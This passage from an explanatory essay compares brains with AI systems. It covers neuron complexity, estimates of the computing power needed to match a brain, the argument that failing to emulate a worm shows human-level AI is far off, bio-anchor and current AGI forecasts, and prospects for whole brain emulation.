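A system can be hard to imitate even if it does little useful computation. Suppose a device has 20 switches, and a table assigns a random "yes" or "no" to each of their 2²⁰ possible settings. Copying the device exactly takes about a million bits, but its answers solve no problem. Difficulty also depends on what does the imitating, so a system that is hard to imitate isn't necessarily more capable than its imitator. For example, a person working out the output of one GPT-3 hidden unit on paper would have to do 12,288 multiplications, which would take about 34 hours at ten seconds each.

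Some of a neuron's complexity may have little to do with computation. Ion channels are limited to the proteins that evolution produced, and cells have to save energy and stay alive. Studies that train artificial networks to imitate neurons can't show how much of the complexity is useful, because they score a network on how well it reproduces a cell's spikes, whether or not those spikes help the animal do anything.

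A more direct test is to build networks from complicated units and see whether they perform better. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) did this with a modified ELM neuron in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*. They controlled each neuron's complexity by changing how many memory values it had. A complex neuron uses more parameters, so a network with a fixed number of parameters can have either many simple neurons or a few complex ones.

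The researchers tested the networks on two tasks, adding two spoken digits encoded as spikes and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. Networks with neurons of intermediate complexity did best on both. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters for the text task, the best network changed from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Intermediate complexity also did best when they limited computing time instead of parameters.

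Spieler, Martius and Levina explain the result by treating each neuron as a noisy channel. Giving a neuron more parameters makes its signal more accurate, but only up to a point, while extra neurons add information that increasingly overlaps with what the others carry. The best design balances the number of parameters per neuron against the number of neurons, and a larger budget allows more of both.

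This is better evidence than the imitation studies provide that a complicated neuron can be worth the extra computation. Imitating the pyramidal cell took about 20 memory values, which is within the range of 15 to 25 that worked best in these networks, but the best number rises with the size of the network, so the match may be a coincidence. The networks were also tiny compared with modern language models, and nobody knows whether a model the size of K3 would benefit from more complex units.

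### Elephants, whales and bees

The total number of neurons in a brain does not determine intelligence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. About 98% of them are in the cerebellum.

About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum. Nearly all of these are granule cells, tiny neurons with only about four inputs each, whereas a pyramidal cell in the cortex has thousands. Even 8,000 parameters would be far too many for a granule cell. The few people born without a cerebellum usually have trouble with movement and speech, but some can walk, talk and live fairly ordinary lives, which would be very surprising if every neuron contributed equally to intelligence.

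Counting only the neurons in the cortex gives about 16 billion for humans and 6 billion for elephants, which better fits the usual view of their relative intelligence. But the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion. These whales may be more intelligent than people realise, or their neurons may be slower or less well connected, and we can't tell which from neuron counts alone.

A honeybee has about a million neurons, less than a quarter of the number of hidden units in GPT-3. Yet it can learn which flowers contain nectar after a few visits, navigate home over several kilometres, and learn to choose whichever of two patterns matches one it has just seen. Kimi K3 can write software, but nobody would expect it to control a mouse's body, even though it has almost four times as many units as a mouse has neurons and probably more than ten times as many parameters as a mouse has synapses.

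Counts of neurons or parameters are more useful for comparing systems with similar designs. Among language models with the same design and enough training data, larger ones generally predict text better. Neuron counts may also help explain differences between closely related animals whose brains have similar proportions. A brain and a language model differ in design, training and tasks, so the ratio of their sizes cannot show how their abilities compare.

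### The computing power needed to match a brain's performance

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of brains and computers by operations per second. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He considers four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. The computer doesn't have to work like a brain, so this is different from the computing power needed to run an emulation.

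The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The simplest version is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and ten operations per spike at each synapse, the estimate is 10¹⁵ operations per second. With 0.1 spikes per second and one operation per spike, it falls to 10¹³. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike per second and 100 operations per spike, it rises to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith finds the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Most earlier estimates used the same formula and differed mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because a mistake in the formula would affect them all.

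The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations per second, and multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. However, the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Carlsmith also considers estimates based on the visual cortex, but it is unclear how much of the visual cortex's work artificial systems reproduce, and he gives the functional method less weight than other methods.

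The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires a further assumption, for example that a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

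The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by comparing how quickly brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals per second cross the brain's connections, then assumed that a brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as certain computers. This gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but there is no particular reason why the ratios should be similar. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and hasn't checked the estimates.

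Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and says his choice of experts may have favoured lower estimates.

The most doubtful assumption is that 1 to 100 operations per spike can cover everything important that happens in synapses and dendrites. The imitation studies give another way to estimate the compute needed. If an imitation uses each parameter once per simulated millisecond, with two operations per use, the 2021 network would need 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 1.7 × 10²¹ for 86 billion. The smallest version from 2023 would need 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for the whole brain. Even the lower figure is above Carlsmith's range, but it is based on treating every granule cell as a pyramidal cell and on predicting spikes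 to the millisecond, a precision that many tasks may not require.

Experts disagree about such details partly because some assume that a simple model is good enough until someone shows otherwise, while others assume that the biological details matter until someone shows they can be left out. Carlsmith points out that a complete working model of a small animal's nervous system would help settle the matter, but nobody has built one, even for the worm.

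The estimate also covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, although Zanichelli and colleagues identify these as the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains. He also does not estimate how hard it would be to create the software. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. He cites an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

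Carlsmith's work supports the claim that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has a good chance of being powerful enough to match a brain's performance. This doesn't show that such a computer would match a brain, so forecasts based on brain-sized computing need further assumptions. His estimate is also not a minimum. Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, at two operations for each parameter in use, so writing 50 tokens a second takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is at the bottom of his range, and K3 already does some kinds of intellectual work at that rate. More efficient software might do the same work with less computing power.

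### Experience and training data

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words. A person who hears or reads 20,000 words a day encounters about 146 million in 20 years. GPT-3's training text was therefore about 1,500 times as long, and later models have trained on far more.

The comparison reverses if it includes what people see. If each eye sends the brain 10 million bits per second, the two eyes send about 1,000 terabytes over 20 years, at 16 waking hours a day. GPT-3's training text is about 1.2 terabytes, at four characters per token. But much of the visual data is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, and nobody knows how to convert a second of sight into an equivalent number of words.

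Evolution has also shaped the brain's initial wiring, just as it gave flies circuits for taste and motion that seem to need little learning. That history could count as a kind of training, but it reaches each new brain only through its genes, which contain far too little information to specify every synapse. The data comparison can therefore support the claim that people learn language from much less text than current models do, but not that they learn from less information overall.

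### Hinton's argument about knowledge and connections

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, has compared connection counts to argue that AI systems may learn better than brains. He estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, and said that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Fortune, 2023). In an interview with Scott Pelley, reposted by Digital Scholarship, he said this suggests that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Taken literally, his figures imply that GPT-4 stores tens of thousands of times as much knowledge per connection as a person does.

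OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4, but Hinton's argument hardly depends on the exact number, because Kimi K3 also has far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, and its written knowledge covers more subjects than any person could master. The problems with his argument are what he counts as knowledge and how he explains the difference.

Language models are best suited to knowledge that can be written down as facts. People also know how to tie shoelaces, recognise hundreds of faces, and judge whether a chair will hold their weight. Many of the brain's synapses serve sight, movement and control of the body. If only 1% of the brain's synapses stored facts, its apparent disadvantage in facts stored per connection would shrink by a factor of 100.

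The amount of text matters even more. A person who has read or heard 146 million words cannot know most of what 225 billion words contain, however well the brain learns. A fair comparison of the two learning methods would give both the same information and test how much each retained. Hinton's comparison instead reflects very different amounts of reading.

Brains may also have little need to store facts compactly. A person with 10¹⁴ synapses who encounters 146 million words has almost 700,000 synapses per word. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.3 words per parameter, which is almost 900,000 times as much text per connection. A learning method that suits a brain might use many connections to learn quickly from a few experiences, while one that suits a language model has to fit a great deal of text into relatively few parameters. The model's denser storage would then reflect the amount of text it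 has to fit into each parameter, and wouldn't make its learning method better in general.

Hinton partly answers the criticism that language models need too much data. He argues that people used to compare an MIT student, who already knows a great deal, with a network that started from nothing. When the student and a trained language model both face a new task, he says, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller. This is a fair objection to the older comparison, but a language model that learns from examples in its prompt doesn't change its weights, so its success there isn't evidence of a better way to put knowledge into connections.

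An AI system doesn't need as many parameters as a brain has synapses to know more facts than a person does, because about a trillion parameters can hold more written knowledge than any person has.

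## Does the failure to emulate small brains show that human-level AI is far off?

Storing facts is only one part of human-level AI, which would have to do the full range of mental work that people do. Some sceptics think such AI must be a long way off because nobody can yet emulate even a worm. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can emulate the worm's 302 neurons.
2. People who cannot emulate a simple brain cannot build a machine that matches the abilities of a complex one.
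3. Human-level AI is therefore far off.

Some optimists also base their forecasts on the brain, but they expect human-level AI soon because computers are approaching the brain's computing power.

### Who uses the worm, and against what

Most writers who cite the worm are arguing about mind uploading rather than AI in general. Big Think's *Attention Ray Kurzweil* asks how anyone can hope to simulate 100 billion neurons when nobody can simulate 302, but concludes only that mind uploading isn't near. Indiana Public Media's *C. elegans Casts Doubt On Kurzweil's Impending Singularity* (2019) likewise cites the worm to question the hope of downloading consciousness onto an electronic brain.

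In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) called the worm a "sobering lesson" because there was still no working model of its nervous system two decades after its wiring diagram appeared. They doubted that modelling the brain would lead to a conscious machine within a few decades. They thought a more plausible way to build one was to start with an abstract design resembling a mammal's brain and let it evolve.

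The science fiction writer Ted Chiang comes closer to the full argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). Biologists know the worm's genome, the ancestry of each of its cells and its wiring, yet they still don't fully understand its behaviour. Chiang suggests that we will probably need most of our 86 billion neurons to understand the worm's 302, which he takes as a bad sign for our chances of understanding ourselves. He argues mainly against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors, but he also judges that even one human-equivalent AI is a long way off.

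The failure to emulate the worm supports Chiang's point about understanding more than it supports the forecast. AI developers improve their models without fully understanding how they work inside. Chiang anticipates this reply and doubts that anyone has good candidates for "intelligence knobs" that people could turn without such understanding. Developers have since made models far more capable, largely by training them with more computing power, so computing power is at least one such knob.

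None of these writers defends the claim that matching a mind requires emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, do. In outline, they argue that

- the only way to build an AI as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software
- an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour
- nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is one
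- human-level AI is therefore impossible.

This is the strongest version of the argument because it gives a reason to expect the failures to continue. If it is right, better measurements won't make the worm projects succeed, and machines will never reach even the general intelligence of a crow. Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree, since they think emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence at every level.

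Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that today's mathematics can't model the brain precisely, and don't prove that no other kind of model could. He also asks why an AI would need exact predictions when people manage without them. A self-driving car can drive as well as a person without being provably safe, as long as it causes no more serious accidents than people do. His most important objection is that AI researchers mostly want to match what the brain does, so they don't need to emulate it.

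### Copying a mechanism and matching what it does

Nobody has emulated a worm in the strict sense of reproducing the internal causes of its behaviour. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* traces attempts back to about 1997 and jokes that every five years, a full simulation is due within the next decade. The main obstacle has been a lack of measurements of how the worm's neurons behave and affect each other. Engineers can easily emulate a worm in the looser sense of matching a few behaviours, for example by building a robot that crawls towards a chemical.

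Rapaport applies the distinction between emulation and simulation to single abilities. Suppose a person multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. A computer working in binary might instead add 17 × 16 = 272 and 17 × 8 = 136. Both get 408. The computer matches the person's ability to multiply, and engineers could build it without studying a brain.

The worm argument assumes that copying a simple system is easier than matching the performance of a complex one, but this is often false. Chess programs have beaten the world's best players since the 1990s, yet nobody can emulate a beginner's brain. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* accepts that scientists probably won't fully understand even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future. But it argues that reinventing the brain's main algorithms need not be hard, because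 that doesn't require copying details such as spikes.

People often illustrate the point with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Engineers built them without first understanding how insects fly. The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903, and airliners had been crossing the Atlantic for decades before biologists worked out, in the 1990s, how a hovering insect gets enough lift.

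The analogy with flight has limits. Flight is one ability, and anyone can see whether a machine has it, whereas intelligence is many abilities with no agreed test. Aeroplanes also can't do everything birds do, such as land on a twig or find their own food. And early aeroplane designers could measure lift in a wind tunnel, but AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence. The analogy shows that copying isn't always necessary, but whether a given mental ability requires copying the brain has to be judged by what machines built without brain data can do.

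### What AI has done without brain data

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a computer proof checker certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it. In December, Anthropic published an AI-generated counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

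The strongest models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of such tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions already felt "much too conservative".

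Developers built these models without a connectome or recordings of neurons, though they borrowed the general idea of a network of simple units from neuroscience and trained the models on text that humans wrote. A proof that nobody had found before cannot have been in the training data, which counts against the sceptical view that the models copy the results of human thought and will fail on problems the text doesn't cover.

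Koch and Tononi's article also proposed a test of machine consciousness: show a computer a film still of a liquor store robbery and ask what is happening and why one man has his hands up. In 2008 no program came close to passing. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions about photographs, though a determined judge might still find scenes that confuse them, and their answers don't show that they are conscious. Engineers have thus matched much of an ability that Koch and Tononi considered very hard, although no one has yet emulated the worm, the problem they called a sobering lesson.

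The results also challenge Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines will never master language, which they consider both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. They could reply that today's chatbots, however fluent, have not mastered it. But chatbots can already do so much conversation, mathematics and programming without emulating a brain that the claim that the remaining abilities require emulation needs a separate argument for each one.

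### Better reasons for doubt

Some sceptics point to particular abilities, such as learning from few examples. GPT-3's training text was about 1,500 times as long as what a person hears or reads in 20 years. Hinton notes that trained models can pick up new tasks from few examples, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The proofs and programs show that a system can do expert work even if it needed many examples in training. Learning from few examples matters more in work that leaves little written record, such as managing a particular team. The best evidence would come from giving people and AI systems the same unfamiliar job and the same small amount of experience with it.

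Brains also keep learning throughout life, and even a worm learns which smells lead to food. A typical language model's weights stay fixed after its release. The model can save notes and reread them, but it may not improve with practice as an employee does. Tests that last weeks or months are the most relevant to this difference, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) includes AI's continued struggle to run a business among its evidence. Running a business requires many decisions whose results only become clear later, so AI's failure at it is much better evidence of a missing ability than researchers' failure to emulate a worm.

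AI is also weak at controlling a body. A fly can walk, fly and land upside down with a brain of 140,000 neurons, and engineers have long found such skills harder to reproduce than chess or algebra. How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. A system that can do any office job but can't clear a table would meet a definition limited to mental work.

Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience* raises a more general doubt by pointing out that several systems beneath the cortex support complex thought. It suggests that AI researchers have overemphasised the cortex because its uniform layers look more like an artificial network than those systems do. These points show that AI differs from a brain, but not which tasks AI will fail at.

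Finally, if neurons compute more than artificial units, matching a brain's abilities may take more computing power than people have assumed. The studies that trained artificial networks to imitate one cortical neuron support this. But Kimi K3 already does some kinds of intellectual work with computing power at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the whole brain. So the complexity of neurons increases the computing power needed for emulation, but not necessarily for AI.

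### From computing power to a date

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power to predict when supercomputers would match it. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives that estimate as 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of the figure in Carlsmith's account, and says it led Moravec to predict human-level AI in about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

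The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision, 240 times fewer, though the gap is narrower at lower precision. Kurzweil also predicted in the 1990s that computers would match all human intellectual and emotional capabilities by 2029, and he repeats the date in StarTalk's *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*. That date now looks more plausible than it did to most people then, even though cheap hardware fell well short of his forecast.

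Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, objects that such forecasts leave out most of what determines the date. The objection can be put as an inequality. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what people know about building AI, and R(K) the computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec could plot H, but nobody knew R or how quickly K would grow. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution's design uses. Engineers might need far more if they have less knowledge than that design embodies, or less if they have better methods. Yudkowsky expects that they will eventually need less. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to work in parallel even on problems that a fast computer could solve with less computation by working one step at a time.

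Small animals provide evidence for this objection. A single chip from the 1980s could have simulated more neurons than a worm has, if the neuron models were simple, but after four decades of sufficient hardware, nobody has emulated a worm. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about behaviour: if enough computing power made the rest easy, the supercomputers of the time should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility. The failure to emulate a worm is therefore much better evidence against inferring human-level AI from hardware alone than against human-level AI itself.

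Yudkowsky also compares computing power to energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that figure to predict when AI will reach human level. Schons estimates, for example, that a fruit fly's entire life takes only as much energy as a modern AI model uses in a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks brains and AI systems use computation just as differently.

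Comparing computation to watts goes a little too far, because training language models with more computation has made them better in a fairly regular way, whereas giving a computer more watts doesn't make it more intelligent. The brain's computing power might still be a poor guide to how much computation human-level AI needs.

### Biological anchors

The most careful forecast of this kind is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which Cotra wrote while at Open Philanthropy. It estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Cotra improved on Moravec by estimating the computation needed to train a system as well as to run it.

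Cotra used several biological quantities, or anchors, to guess how much computation training would take. One was the total computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. Roundworms are so numerous that this estimate could be based on them alone. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

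The central anchors assume a model that uses about as much computing power as a brain. In simplified form,

training computation = FLOP/s of the model × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example matter because it may take a long time to find out whether the model did well on a task. Suppose the model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The table shows how long developers would need to get from that amount of computation to the required amount at two rates of growth.

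| Model's time per example | Operations needed | Years at 3.6-fold growth a year | Years at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10²⁸ | 9 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10³¹ | 15 | 8 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10³⁵ | 22 | 12 |

Cotra's own calculation also gave weight to much larger requirements, such as the evolutionary one, which is partly why its dates were later. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she summarised the 2020 result as a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By then she had moved her personal median to about 2040.

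The growth rates in the table come from Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson implied that effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Using later data, John Crox found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year. The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the predicted 1.3 times. Cotra had based the 1.3 figure mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said in the report that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

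When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. This suggests that Cotra's method was better than its headline result. The biology also matters little when growth is this fast. If neurons compute so much that training takes 1,000 times as many operations, the estimated date is about five years later at the slower rate and three years later at the faster one. That assumes the growth continues, which gets harder as data centres become more expensive.

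Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because researchers would find a route that needed less compute than the one Cotra modelled, unless the existing route succeeded sooner. No completely new approach has replaced large neural networks, and progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky's essay suggested, but his expectation of earlier dates looks right. He also mentioned mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that could reduce the compute needed for training, though he doubted that it would succeed. Kimi K3 uses this technique to run only a small share of its parameters for each token.

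*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) is more critical, arguing that estimating the computation required for human-level AI is the hard part, that Cotra got it badly wrong, and that later forecasters improved the model by discarding its biological anchors. No experiment has yet settled the correct requirement, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Alexander concedes that the anchors may have averaged out to a sensible number by luck. Yudkowsky gave few numbers, so his forecast is harder to score than Cotra's.

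### Current estimates for human-level AI

Recent forecasts mostly start from what AI systems can do. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, based mainly on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that timelines shortened slightly further.

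Two founders of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, have also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but they define it differently. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his estimate. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *'It's Soon'* (2026), in The Free Press Journal, reports Hassabis's estimate.

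| Forecaster | Target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | all human intellectual and emotional capabilities | by 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding | median of mid-2028 (early 2026 forecast) |
| Legg | minimal AGI | over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years of October 2026 |

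The dates are close together, but the targets are not equally hard. An AI could replace every programmer at a company without being able to derive general relativity from the physics of 1911. Legg and Hassabis also work for a company that sells AI, which gives them unusually good information but also an interest in keeping expectations high.

Legg and Hassabis both did neuroscience research before founding DeepMind, but neither defines human-level AI by neurons, synapses or the brain's computing power. Hassabis's comment on when it will arrive, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", appears to refer to progress in AI. A successful emulation of the worm would be little evidence about whether a system can meet their definitions, and it would not change the METR measurements behind Kokotajlo's forecast.

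## Emulation as a route to human-level AI, and when it might arrive

Some researchers once expected the first machine with human-level intelligence to be a copy of a human brain. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation had a well-defined goal, which engineers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". Researchers could count the neurons they had mapped, for example, but had no comparable way to measure how much of human intelligence a chess program had.

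*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model needs only the electrical detail of neurons' membranes, and that emulations of simple mammals could come one or two decades earlier. It based these dates on the price of computing, estimating that $1 billion would buy a fast enough computer for a human brain sometime between 2022 and 2049. It also found no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

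Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats emulation as one of several routes to machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom didn't expect emulation to succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the necessary technologies didn't exist yet. He thought AI could in principle arrive sooner, through a single unforeseen insight.

The economist Robin Hanson was more confident in emulation. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that emulated people, or "ems", arrive before any other human-level AI, probably within about a century. Employers could copy a skilled em as often as they liked, so wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an em, and the economy might double every month or so. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10%. At that rate, covering the full distance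 would take 200 to 400 years.

Developers of large neural networks overturned that extrapolation within a decade. Emulation progressed more slowly than its supporters had hoped, and nobody has yet emulated even a worm. Max Schons wrote in an October 2025 introduction on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website that language models may reach human-scale intelligence by imitating people, without being digital brains. Many forecasters now expect human-level AI by about 2030, but hardly anyone expects a human emulation by then.

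### Present estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade. They estimate that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The project would show how much data a good model needs and which biological details it can leave out, which they want to know before anyone attempts a mammal.

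Schons, who led their report, expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that either could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulations to be of a typical brain, not a particular person's.

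These dates depend on software taking over nearly all proofreading and on researchers learning to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which Schons calls speculative. His budget for the human emulation also assumes that prices keep falling. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human emulation is probably a few decades away, and it repeated the estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. This is hardly independent support, because Anton Arkhipov, one of the institute's researchers, co-wrote Zanichelli's report.

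Eon Systems has a much more ambitious target. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* report that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its virtual fly, or by about spring 2028. Andregg gave no date for a mouse when he announced the fly. The US programme BRAIN CONNECTS aimed to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and the McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a complete map to take another 10 to 15 years. Eon would therefore need either a breakthrough in mapping or to invent most of the wiring.

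A company that makes up the wiring needs only enough computers to claim it has simulated a mouse brain. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts that the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha claimed a mouse brain simulation in 2007 and a cat brain simulation in 2009. Henry Markram of Blue Brain responded to the second claim with an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer.

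In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) estimated when emulation might arrive by repeatedly drawing random values for the unknowns, including the level of detail needed, funding, and progress in scanning and neuroscience. The simulations gave emulation a significant chance of arriving before 2064, if it is feasible at all. In runs where it arrived early, a coarse model of the brain was usually enough, while in late runs computing power was more often the obstacle.

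### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Thirty-three were experts on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. But only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, even one that included its biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

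Respondents then considered an animal's brain preserved almost perfectly with chemicals and extreme cold. In this scenario, scientists had a complete structural map of the brain and recordings of every type of brain cell from other animals of the species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that scientists could in theory use these to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if they also had recordings from that animal's own brain cells. For the easier task of decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41%, but few respondents may have put the chance near that figure, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

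Respondents also gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. The survey required an emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's. The table shows the median answers beside Schons's estimates.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident | Schons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 | – |
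| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 | 2030s |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 | late 2040s |

Schons's date for human emulation is decades earlier than the year by which the median neuroscientist surveyed gave it even a 10% chance. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Schons means a convincing model of a typical brain, which is easier to build than the indistinguishable copy of a particular brain that the survey asked about. Schons also assumes that someone funds the work and that a fly or fish emulation succeeds first, while the survey question included neither condition.

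The median date for human emulation is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Anyone who expected emulation in 2110 had to pick a date 15 years off. Only 12.1% of the memory experts and 7.3% of the conference group responded. The invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to answer, but few respondents are likely to have studied the cost of microscopes or proofreading. The survey is better evidence of how divided neuroscientists are about memory than of when emulation will arrive.

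### What advanced AI could speed up

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, divides the work into two problems. Scanning records the structure and molecules of a particular brain. "Functionalization" turns the scan into a working model, which requires the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. AI could help with both, but it can't speed up every step equally. In simplified form, the time needed is

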